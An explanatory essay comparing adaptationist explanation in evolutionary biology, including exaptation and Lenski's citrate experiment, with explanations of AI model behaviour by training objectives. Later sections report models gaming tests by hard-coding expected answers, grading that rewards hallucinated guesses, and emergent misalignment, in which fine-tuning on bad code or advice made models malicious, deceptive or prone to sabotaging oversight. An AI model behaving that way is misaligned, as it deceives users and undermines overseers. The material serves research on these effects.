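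The fossils rule out flight as the first use of feathers but don't show what the first use was. Gould and Vrba described a popular sequence, without claiming it was correct, in which feathers first kept the animals warm, longer feathers on the arms then helped them catch insects, and these longer feathers became useful for flight. *Adaptation and Exaptation* (2022) also traces feathers to structures that regulated heat. The evidence for the insect stage is weaker. The palaeontologist John Ostrom inferred it from the wing skeleton of *Archaeopteryx*, an early bird, which he thought was well designed for seizing prey. The idea of exaptation should make us cautious about inferring history from design in this way.

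The black heron of Africa is a more recent example. It stands in shallow water and spreads its wings into a canopy, and the shade helps it see fish. Its wings do not seem to differ from those of close relatives that never hunt this way, so Gould and Vrba call the wing an exaptation for fishing. The habit of spreading the wings seems to have a genetic basis, and they call it an adaptation.

### Whether everything is an exaptation

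Darwin wrote, in a passage that Fitch quotes, that almost every part of every living being had probably served other purposes in a slightly different form. If so, almost everything is an exaptation, and the term does not separate one kind of trait from another. The blog post *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), from Why Evolution Is True, makes a similar objection, using penguins as an example. Their wings are modified versions of wings once used for flight. The earliest known penguins already swam and could not fly, but their wings were less modified for swimming than those of later penguins. The post treats this as ordinary adaptation, which always works on existing structures, and concludes that a change of function needs no new term.

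Gould and Vrba had expected something like this. They replied that a complex organ is usually a mixture, in which the inherited structure is an exaptation for the new use and the later improvements are adaptations. This is a good answer, but it means that biologists should stop asking which of the two a whole wing is. They should ask instead where the structure came from, what changed it afterwards and what keeps it in the population now:

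| Trait | Origin | Later modification | Likely reason it persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin's wing | Wing of a flying ancestor | Reshaped for swimming | Swimming |
| Black heron's wing | Wing of a flying ancestor | None known for fishing | Flight, perhaps also fishing |
| Open seams in a young mammal's skull | Growth pattern also found in reptiles and birds | Unclear | Growth and birth |
| *Tyrannosaurus* front legs | Longer legs of its ancestors | Shrank, for disputed reasons | Unknown while the animal lived |

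Biologists need different evidence for each question. Fossils and comparisons between species can reveal a trait's origin. To find later modifications, biologists can compare a species with relatives that lack the new use, as with the heron. To learn what maintains a trait, they can measure its effect on fitness today or look for populations in which the supposed benefit has disappeared, as it did for the kittiwake's habit of removing eggshells.

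Some of the dispute is therefore only about words. Suppose that selection now removes mutations that close the skull too early, because babies with closed skulls die at birth. Biologists who define an adaptation as any trait that selection maintains for an effect would call the open seams an adaptation for birth. Gould and Vrba would call them an exaptation, though both sides can agree on how the skull evolved.

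A benefit can even be irrelevant to all three questions. *More Thumbs Than Rules* (Mastrogiorgio, Felin and colleagues, 2022) describes how footballers reach a moving ball by running so that the angle of their gaze to it stays constant. Predators use the same rule to catch prey. The rule is very useful in football, but it is far older than the game, and nobody thinks humans have kept the ability because of football.

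### Replaying evolution in a flask

Gould also believed that history strongly affects which traits evolve. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined replaying the tape of life and predicted that any replay would take a path "radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, 2016). Richard Lenski has made it possible to replay the history of some bacteria, though nobody can do this for animals.

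In February 1988, Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical cells. Every day, researchers move one per cent of each population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in six to seven doublings. They also freeze samples every 500 generations, according to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*. Frozen cells can be revived, so researchers can restart a population from any of these points.

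The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. The liquid also contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. The large dose of citrate is left over from a 1950 recipe, in which researchers used it to help penicillin kill unwanted cells. According to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018), cells in one population began to use citrate after about 31,500 generations. By 33,000 generations, their descendants could use all of it and had taken over most of the population.

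The first step depended on an existing gene, *citT*, which makes a protein that brings citrate into the cell. *E. coli* normally uses this gene only without oxygen. A mutation placed a second copy beside a genetic switch that works in oxygen. In Gould and Vrba's terms, the protein was an exaptation for feeding on citrate in the flask. A later mutation activated another transporter, which let the cells take in much more citrate.

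There are two possible explanations for why only one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use citrate. The necessary mutation might be very rare and equally unlikely at any time, or earlier mutations might have made the change more likely. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by restarting evolution from frozen cells of different ages. Under the first explanation, old and recent cells should have produced citrate users equally often.

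*Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (The Panda's Thumb, 2008) reports that no citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 early samples. If one ancestral cell in 2.8 trillion had evolved citrate use, the 8.4 trillion ancestral cells would have included three citrate users on average, with only about a 5 per cent chance of including none. Cells from later samples did evolve citrate use, though rarely. Blount and colleagues concluded that some mutation had made the change more likely by generation 20,000.

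### What the earlier mutations did

Leon and colleagues investigated why the starting point mattered. They inserted an active copy of *citT* into 25 strains from different times and let each compete with a matching strain without it. Most strains close to the successful lineage fell into four groups:

| Strains | Effect of active *citT* on fitness | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
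| Ancestor and early strains | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| About 10,000 to 20,000 generations | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| 25,000 to 27,000 generations | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| From 29,000 generations | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

The first step towards using citrate may therefore have been slightly helpful from the start, but early in the experiment it had to compete with mutations that greatly improved growth on glucose. If a citrate mutant grows 1.7 per cent faster than the ancestor and a glucose mutant grows 10 per cent faster, the citrate mutant doubles 101.7 times and the glucose mutant 110 times while the ancestor doubles 100 times. The ratio of glucose mutants to citrate mutants rises more than 300-fold over that period, so the citrate mutant would probably disappear before acquiring the second mutation.

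Some of the mutations that then spread made the first step harmful. Leon and colleagues suspect that a mutation in the gene *nadR* was one of them. Further mutations reversed the harm, and by 29,000 generations the population was improving so slowly that a gain of two per cent could compete. So earlier mutations mattered partly because they repaired damage that even earlier ones had done.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, deny that citrate use depended on a rare history. Using another *E. coli* strain, K12, they obtained citrate users within 12 to 100 generations when citrate was the only food. When glucose was also present, they needed only one or two transfers at weekly intervals. Lenski's strain, B, has a genetic defect that K12 lacks, so it needs an extra mutation to use citrate fully. Minnich and Hovde estimate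 a one in 100,000 chance of activating *citT* and a one in a billion chance of the extra mutation, which multiply to one in 100 trillion. They estimate that roughly 100 trillion cells had lived by generation 33,000.

The multiplication gives the chance that one cell acquires both mutations independently. In the experiment, cells with the first mutation multiplied before the second appeared, and a million such cells would have had a million chances to acquire it. The estimate also does not explain why later cells evolved citrate use more often than early ones. The K12 experiments do show that citrate use can evolve quickly under other conditions. Leon and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. When citrate is the only food, cells that cannot use it do not grow, so the first step toward using it helps any strain and does not compete with mutations that improve growth on glucose.

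Part of the disagreement comes from the word "contingent". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) points out that it can mean either that an event is unlikely or that it depends on an earlier event. Minnich and Hovde think all twelve populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly if Lenski had chosen K12. If they are right, the result still depended on history, because strain B had lost a working gene before the experiment began.

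### When evolution repeats itself

The same experiment also supports the opposite view, since mutations in *nadR* spread through all twelve populations. On a larger scale, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010) that similar solutions evolve repeatedly. For example, bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, independently evolved a rotating motor that drives a tail for swimming. If such cases are common, selection often leads to similar results from different starting points.

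Gould and Lewontin attributed the relationship between brain and body size across vertebrate species to selection because it recurs in so many groups. But shared ways of growing can also produce the same feature repeatedly. They described the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher's work on a pattern of diverging lines that appears throughout the molluscs, as ribs, grooves or coloured marks. Some clams with the coloured pattern live buried in sediment, where nothing can see it. In one unusual clam, a version of the pattern forms translucent windows that let light through to algae living inside, but this use cannot explain why so many other molluscs have the pattern.

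A recurring trait is better evidence of selection when it develops in different ways in the same kind of environment. Populations of the West Indian land snail *Cerion* on rocky, windy coasts almost always have white, thick, squat shells. Gould and Lewontin report at least two ways of growing a white shell, two of thickening it and three of making it squat, which gives 12 combinations. All 12 occur in the Bahamas. A shared pattern of growth cannot easily explain this, so selection for that kind of shell is the more likely cause.

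The snails also show that a good design may be weak evidence of its history, especially when many routes lead to the same design. A biologist who finds a white, squat shell on a windy coast can reasonably infer what selection favoured, but not which of the twelve routes the population took.

The lack of a trait is also hard to interpret when outcomes depend on earlier mutations. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's populations were at 82,000 generations in September 2025, according to *LTEE Updates* (2025), and Minnich and Hovde report that the other eleven have still not evolved citrate use. The history of the successful population suggests that the others have not acquired the right mutations in a workable order. A biologist who assumed that each population had found the best available way to live might instead look for a hidden disadvantage of eating citrate.

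A mutation's present effect can also mislead biologists about its history. Before citrate use evolved, a mutation in a gene called *gltA* helped the bacteria grow on acetate, a waste product of their growth on glucose. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* explains that the mutation also helped the first citrate users survive. Once their descendants could use citrate well, the same mutation became harmful, and selection favoured new mutations that reversed its effect. A biologist who tested it only in these later bacteria would have no reason to suspect that it had ever been beneficial.

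## What a training objective explains about an AI model

Researchers sometimes explain what an AI model does by what its training favoured, much as biologists explain a trait by what natural selection favoured. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) study AI models by asking what problem the models developed to solve. They liken this approach to adaptationist explanation and cite Gould and Lewontin for the point that such explanations can mislead. How far Gould and Lewontin's objections apply to AI models depends on how training differs from evolution.

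### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. It is a neural network, whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe the main stage of training, next-word prediction, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. The parameters start at random values. The training procedure feeds the network passages of text, mostly from the internet, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every word that could come next. After "I wrote a", for example, "letter" should get a high probability and "waffle" a low one. The procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the network gives the word that actually came next.

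The training objective is the quantity that this procedure reduces or increases. In next-word prediction it is a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word, averaged over the text. A model that gave "letter" a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 on that word, and one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Developers reduce the loss by gradient descent. For each parameter, this method calculates how steeply the loss would rise if the parameter increased, and takes a small step in the opposite direction:

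new value = old value − step size × slope

The resulting model continues text well but may not answer questions helpfully. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions followed by good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

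### What corresponds to fitness

The comparison with evolution puts the training objective in the place of fitness and a model's behaviour in the place of a trait. McCoy and colleagues also consider the training data and the design of the network, which correspond roughly to an environment and to constraints:

| In evolution | In training |
|---|---|
| Fitness | Score on the training objective |
| Trait | Behaviour of the trained model |
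| Environment | Training text, tasks and graders |
| Constraint | Design of the network, and its parameters at the start of each stage |

An explanation by objective accounts for a behaviour by how it improved the score during training. Several differences between training and evolution make such explanations easier to test than adaptationist explanations in biology, though some of these differences also create new difficulties.

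Biologists have to work out what selection favoured, and they usually measure a stand-in for fitness, such as eggs fertilised per minute. Developers write an AI model's training objective into a program, so researchers don't have to infer it. Rewards from human graders are a partial exception, because nobody can list everything that makes a grader prefer one answer. But even when the objective is known, saying that a behaviour reduced the loss is no more informative than saying that a gull's behaviour increased its fitness. Researchers still have to show that the behaviour improved the score, and through which of its effects.

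Natural selection acts on variants that arise whether or not they are useful, while gradient descent calculates which small changes will help. Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, describes gradient descent as a directed form of selection that strengthens useful patterns among the random starting parameters and weakens others. This makes it a much weaker objection that the right mutation may never arise, or may disappear by chance while it is still rare. Other objections still apply, because gradient descent moves in small steps from the model's current state and can miss a better solution that lies beyond a worse one, as a population can on one of Wright's local peaks. Chance also affects the result through the starting parameters and the order of the training text.

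Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection, because it can reward only answers the model produces. Suppose a model solves a programming task properly in 1 per cent of its attempts and cheats the automatic tests in 10 per cent, and both earn full reward. At first, the procedure will reinforce cheating ten times as often as proper solutions. The model's earlier training therefore influences the outcome in the same way as developmental bias, by making some variants more common than others.

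Researchers can also repeat training with one thing changed, such as the data or the reward, and compare the resulting models. Barash's study of bluebirds lacked this kind of comparison, and Lenski could make it only with organisms he could freeze and revive. But training the largest models is so expensive that researchers make most of these comparisons on smaller ones, which may behave differently.

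Most models are trained on several objectives in turn, and developers also choose among the resulting versions. If they release the version that scores highest on a test, that test has influenced the released model even if it wasn't used in gradient descent. An explanation of a behaviour must therefore name the stage at which it arose. McCoy and colleagues draw a parallel with the mammalian body, which evolved for walking on four legs, and this helps explain why people who walk on two get back pain. Similarly, someone who uses a model to write software may misunderstand its errors if she assumes it was trained only for that.

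Finally, unlike wild animals, models have designers, so a behaviour may exist because a developer wanted it and wrote examples of it. This does not fully answer Fodor's objection that natural selection, unlike a dog breeder, has no intentions, because gradient descent responds to the examples and scores rather than to what the developers intended. If a developer wants accurate answers and the graders prefer confident ones, training will favour confidence. "What the model was trained for" can therefore mean what the developers intended or what the objective rewarded, and only the second explains how the parameters changed.

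### Three claims about objectives

Each of Godfrey-Smith's three kinds of adaptationism has a counterpart for AI models. The empirical kind becomes the claim that training objectives explain most of what models do, while network design and chance matter little. The explanatory kind becomes the claim that the big question about models is how they came to be so capable, and that training on an objective is the answer. The methodological kind becomes the advice to begin studying a behaviour by asking how it could have improved the training score.

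McCoy and colleagues hold something close to the methodological claim. They use the objective as a source of hypotheses and write that they do not expect it to explain every property of a model. Successful predictions support the methodological claim but do not establish the empirical one, because nobody has a complete list of a model's behaviours from which to draw a fair sample. Zhang raised the same difficulty about the traits of organisms.

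### A prediction about ciphers

In a 2023 paper, McCoy and colleagues predicted that a model trained on next-word prediction would do better when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability should not matter. One such task is decoding a message in which every letter has moved 13 places along the alphabet. Each message has one right answer, and a person who knows the rule can find it whether or not it makes sense.

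They derived the prediction from Bayes's rule:

P(answer given message) ∝ P(message given answer) × P(answer)

If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor on the right would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second could not change the result. If it has learned the cipher imperfectly, several answers remain possible, and the more probable text has an advantage. Suppose a coded sentence ends "a bridge of their owl", and the model's imperfect decoding makes "owl" match the letters nine times as well as "own". If "own" is 1,000 times as common at the end of such a sentence, the odds still favour "own", the wrong word, by 1,000 to 9, about 111 to 1.

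McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. It correctly decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13 per cent when the answer was an improbable string of words such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

A rival explanation is that the model applies the letter-shifting rule but sometimes slips. If so, slips should be about as common in strange sentences as in ordinary ones, and they should often produce misspelt words. To compare the two explanations, McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but unlikely one, as in the example of the owl. Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 returned the original, more probable sentence more often than the correct one. Knowing the training objective had made it possible to predict both that the models would make errors and which errors they would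 make. With a rarer cipher that moves letters ten places, GPT-4 sometimes produced a famous quotation instead of the message, such as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse at rare tasks than at equally simple common ones. GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. Frequency explains this gap better than the difficulty of reverse sorting does, because GPT-4 scored 82 per cent when sorting numbers into ascending order and 80 per cent for descending order, and web text mentions those two orders about equally often.

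Some errors did not fit this pattern as well. When decoding a cipher that shifts letters two places, GPT-4 wrote "decryption" instead of "decision", even though "decision" is a much more common word. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the instructions, which mentioned ciphers, made related words more likely. They offered this explanation after seeing the errors, but a researcher could test it by rewording the instructions.

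*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the cipher result as a sign of the specific objective these models were trained on. The paper is right that next-word prediction explains well how a model came to favour probable text, but other systems would make the same mistake. A person reading bad handwriting also tends to see "own" rather than "owl", and nobody trained her only to predict the next word. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the models rely on the probability of text than that only this objective could have made them do so. The frequency results also depend on the data. A model trained on the same objective, but with text full of reverse-ordered lists, should do better at reverse order.

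OpenAI trained a later model, o1, by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on an early version. It did much better overall than earlier models but was still sensitive to probability, decoding 92 per cent of the most probable messages and 47 per cent of the least probable. It did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, it formed acronyms correctly 99.9 per cent of the time from the second letters of words and 100 per cent of the time from the first. But when McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", it again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order.

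They conclude that a complete explanation must consider every kind of optimisation that shaped a model. This is reasonable, but it makes the approach harder to refute. If o1 does well, a researcher can credit its training in reasoning, and if it favours probable text, she can credit next-word prediction. To avoid a just-so story, she would have to predict how much each stage should matter before testing the model, or compare models trained with and without one of the stages.

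In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with several ciphers. DeepSeek-R1, another model trained to reason, decoded 47 per cent of familiar texts, such as quotations from Shakespeare, but only 29 per cent of invented private records. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 44 and 29 per cent. The records contain more names and numbers, so probability alone may not explain the gap. Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies, and the effect may be much smaller in current ones.

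### Why language models make things up

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute such errors partly to training on next-word prediction and partly to how developers and researchers grade models afterwards.

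Their account of next-word prediction begins with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn English spelling from many examples, but it can't work out Kalai's birthday from other people's. Always producing "I don't know" would avoid errors but match the training text badly, because people who write about birthdays usually give a date. The objective therefore favours a model that produces dates, even when it has no information about which date is right.

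Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, producing valid statements and sorting valid statements from errors. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid answers / wrong answers) − *δ*

A model can be used as a sorter by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of wrong answers. The sorter is tested on an equal mix of valid statements and errors. The last term, *δ*, is small if the model is well calibrated, which here means it puts about as much total probability on the statements above that threshold as the training text does. If the two totals differed, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce the loss, so gradient descent tends to remove the difference.

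Suppose that a model has no information about somebody's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, and 1/365 is just below 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date. It is right about all the errors and wrong about all the true statements, which gives a sorting error of one half. There are two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", and *δ* is zero because no statement passes the threshold. The error rate must therefore be at least

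2 × 0.5 − 2/364 ≈ 0.995

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997, so the bound is close.

For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often a model trained on next-word prediction will hallucinate. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that if many facts in a sample appear only once, the sample probably missed many others.

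Models surely make some errors by copying mistakes from their training text, and Kalai and colleagues count this among the causes. But copying can explain errors only where the text is wrong. Their account predicts that models would make errors even if every statement in the text were true, mostly about facts the text seldom mentions. This fits the fact that models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, since it is mentioned often. The three different dates for Kalai also look more like guesses than like one copied mistake, though a single example is weak evidence.

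Other hallucinations have more to do with constraints. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Counting the letters gives the right answer, 1. They attribute the error mainly to the model being poorly suited to the task, since the network receives words in chunks, such as "EEP", instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

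### Why guessing survives later training

Developers fine-tune models partly to reduce hallucinations, so next-word prediction alone cannot explain why they persist. Kalai and colleagues blame grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 25 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.25 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. If a wrong answer cost three points, the same guess would earn

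0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 3 = −2

and abstaining would be better. More generally, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. A penalty of three points corresponds to a threshold of 75 per cent. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for that threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

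"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten well-known tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that guessing raises scores on current tests. Gould and Lewontin would want evidence that models guess for this reason. Test scores can affect a model if developers train it with rewards that follow the tests' scoring rule, or if they keep whichever version scores highest. Both are plausible, but Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much either contributes. Perhaps models guess simply because training on next-word prediction made them do so and fine-tuning has not fully corrected it.

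The two explanations predict different results if a developer trains two copies of the same model, one with ordinary grading and one with a penalty for wrong answers. If grading maintains the guessing, the second copy should learn to abstain when its chance of being right is below the threshold set by the penalty. If fine-tuning cannot correct the habit, both copies should go on guessing. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing the tests but do not report this experiment. They reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Later training evidently changed how confidence relates to accuracy, but the results do not show that the scoring of wrong answers caused the change.

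Their account also predicts that models with access to a search engine will still guess when the search finds nothing useful, because the grading still rewards guessing. Missing information alone would also explain guesses in these cases, so researchers can tell the two explanations apart only if they also vary the grading.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

A model need not be trying to get reward, even if reward explains its behaviour. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that people often confuse reward's role in training with the model's goal. In the common kind of reinforcement learning he discussed, the training procedure uses a number, the reward, to change the model's parameters, which strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded action. If developers reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, they strengthen its processes for recognising and picking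 up rubbish, which need not represent the reward.

Turner therefore proposed a demanding test, under which a model pursues reward itself if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. Reward and task completion usually occur together during training, so training doesn't favour a model that pursues reward over one that pursues a tidy room. A researcher has to separate the two to find out which guides the model, as with size and colour in Sober's toy.

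According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that reward is the target of many reinforcement learning algorithms. The post asks for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms these are. Gwern's objection is strongest for systems that plan by predicting the reward of each possible action and choosing the action with the highest prediction, because they use reward when they act as well as when they learn.

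Part of the disagreement comes from the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state, which an agent acts to bring about, from a success metric, which guides how the agent learns. If developers stop training a model before they release it, the success metric no longer changes the model, which acts on what it has already learned. People learn while they act, so the two kinds of goal are easier to confuse in people.

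One part of Turner's case is also weaker for language models. A robot that starts from random parameters has no concept of reward, so early training cannot strengthen reasoning about it. A language model has already learned from its training text what reward is and how people expect AI systems to behave. From the start of reinforcement learning, it could produce reasoning about how to get reward, and the training could make such reasoning more common.

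The evidence does not yet settle whether this happens. In 2025 and 2026, models often scored well in ways their developers did not intend, for example by writing the expected answers to a program's tests directly into the code. This shows that reward shapes behaviour, but a model could cheat because it pursues reward or because rewarded cheating became a habit. A model's written reasoning is also ambiguous when it mentions a high score, since "score" may just mean doing well. When researchers gave a model opportunities to alter the code that computed its reward, it very rarely did. This is evidence against the idea that models will take any chance to get reward, but the experiment tested only one way of pursuing it.

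A better test would remove the reward for a familiar shortcut, tell the model clearly that it had been removed, and leave everything else unchanged. A model that pursues reward should abandon the shortcut immediately, while one acting out of habit should keep using it for some time. Researchers would also have to rule out that the model was just obeying what it took to be an instruction.

### Arguing from human evolution

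Turner supported his argument by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people do not treat leaving as many descendants as possible as their main goal. They pursue food, sex, friendship and status, which used to lead to descendants, but they now use contraception. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues had used the same example to describe a risk in AI. Training may produce a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that goal may differ from the training objective.

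The example refutes the rule that selecting for something always produces a creature that pursues it. But one case cannot show how often the rule fails, or what a particular AI model will pursue instead. The example's relevance to AI also depends on how similar training is to natural selection.

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, argued in 2023 that evolution and AI training are too different for this comparison. Evolution changed genes, which influence how a brain grows and what it finds rewarding. People then learn most of their particular desires during their lives. Evolution could not directly correct a desire in an adult's brain when that desire failed to produce descendants, whereas gradient descent directly changes the parameters that produce a model's behaviour. Pope therefore thinks AI training is more like learning within one human life than like human evolution.

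In the kind of comparison Hubinger and colleagues make, people love ice cream because evolution gave us a taste for sugar and fat, which served our ancestors well but serves us badly now that we have freezers. Pope replies that people come to want ice cream because they eat it and find it rewarding, so their learning is working normally in a new environment. If Pope is right, the example does not show that a fully trained system will suddenly pursue something new after its environment changes.

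*Two notions of a goal* also says that the comparison with evolution does not help explain how reward and goals differ, because people learn their target states from feedback, apart from a few inborn cases such as suckling.

Pope's objection weakens the inference from human evolution to the goals of AI models, but it doesn't show that those goals will match the training objective. Learning within a lifetime can also produce goals that differ from what was rewarded. A child who enjoys playing with a friend may come to care about the friend, and not just about the enjoyment. Developers also use models in situations that training did not cover, where a goal that matched the objective during training may lead to different behaviour. Researchers can retrain AI models with a different source of reward to see which goals they develop, which nobody can do with human evolution. Such experiments are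 better evidence about a model's goals than comparisons with human evolution or human learning.

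## By-products and untested stories in trained AI models

Training can change behaviour that the objective does not measure. A neural network uses the same parameters for many tasks, so an adjustment that improves its answer to one question often changes its answers to others. AI models therefore have by-products, as organisms do. Researchers who look inside a trained model can also make the mistake that Gould and Lewontin attributed to biologists, assuming that any structure they find must be useful.

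### Side effects through shared weights

A model with only two weights is enough to show how side effects arise. It multiplies each weight by one of two input numbers and adds the results:

output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The model's output on the input *a* = (1, 0) is *w*₁, and its output on *b* = (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6*w*₁ + 0.8*w*₂. If a developer trains the model only on *a*, and gradient descent raises the output there by 0.2, then *w*₁ rises by 0.2. *w*₂ does not change, because it does not affect the output on *a*. The output on *b* rises by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, although the training data did not include *b*.

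The size of the side effect depends on how much the two inputs overlap, which here is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. An input of (0, 1) does not overlap with *a*, so its output would stay the same.

The arithmetic matches the earlier example of **G** × *β*, in which selection raised one trait by 0.2 and a correlated trait by 0.12, but the comparison with genetic covariance ends there. A genetic covariance describes differences within a population and would be zero if all its members were genetically identical, whereas the overlap between *a* and *b* exists in a single model. Anyone can calculate that overlap exactly, while biologists have to estimate **G** from data on relatives. In a network with many layers, the corresponding overlap also depends on the current weights, so it changes during training and predicts only the effect of a small step.

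The side effect in this example is also avoidable. Changing the weights by (0.2, −0.15) would raise the output on *a* by 0.2 and leave the output on *b* unchanged, because 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.15 = 0. But changing *w*₁ alone is the smallest adjustment that raises the output on *a* by that amount, so gradient descent would not change both weights this way unless the developer also trained the model to keep its output on *b*. The rise on *b* is a by-product in the looser sense but not a spandrel, because a spandrel would have to accompany every way of raising the output on *a*.

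### Bad code and malicious answers

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a much larger side effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the model.

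According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues did not see the effect after fine-tuning on secure code, so extra training on code alone does not produce it. They also did not see it when the training data presented the insecure code as educational, so learning to write flawed code is not enough either. The flaws and the apparent willingness to harm the user normally occur together, like size and colour in Sober's toy, and the educational data separated them.

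Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then tested how general the effect was in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They reproduced it with insecure code and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on these datasets, gave the models 44 unrelated prompts, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. All the datasets of wrong answers caused misalignment, and none of the datasets of correct answers did. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

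Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. The scoring may partly explain this, because models trained on obviously wrong answers more often gave absurd replies, which Wang and colleagues classified as incoherent.

Fine-tuning on bad advice can make a model broadly misaligned even if it never had safety training, the stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had skipped that stage. Before fine-tuning, the model was not broadly misaligned. It scored 7 per cent on their measure of misalignment, because of a few narrow problems. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did. The fine-tuning must therefore do more than undo safety training.

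Wang and colleagues found the same effect when they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers written by the model they were training. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the wording of the original training answers carried hidden malice because a different model had been told to write wrong answers.

Emergent misalignment has limits. When models learned to cheat on real programming tasks, they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight, but not broadly malicious. Human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Wang and colleagues also reversed the effect in a model trained on insecure code. After they fine-tuned it on 200 harmless examples, the misalignment they measured disappeared.

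As in the two-weight model, a developer can avoid or remove the side effect by also training on other examples. The original objective did not score the malicious answers, so they are a by-product of training on bad code or bad advice. Calling them a by-product does not explain why the model becomes broadly malicious when it could have become merely careless.

### Why the malice spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked about 1,000 whose activity had risen after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that made it most misaligned.

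One of the ten, named the "toxic persona" feature, had the largest effect. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models trained on wrong answers. On this account, GPT-4o could represent a malicious character before fine-tuning, and training on bad answers made that representation more active.

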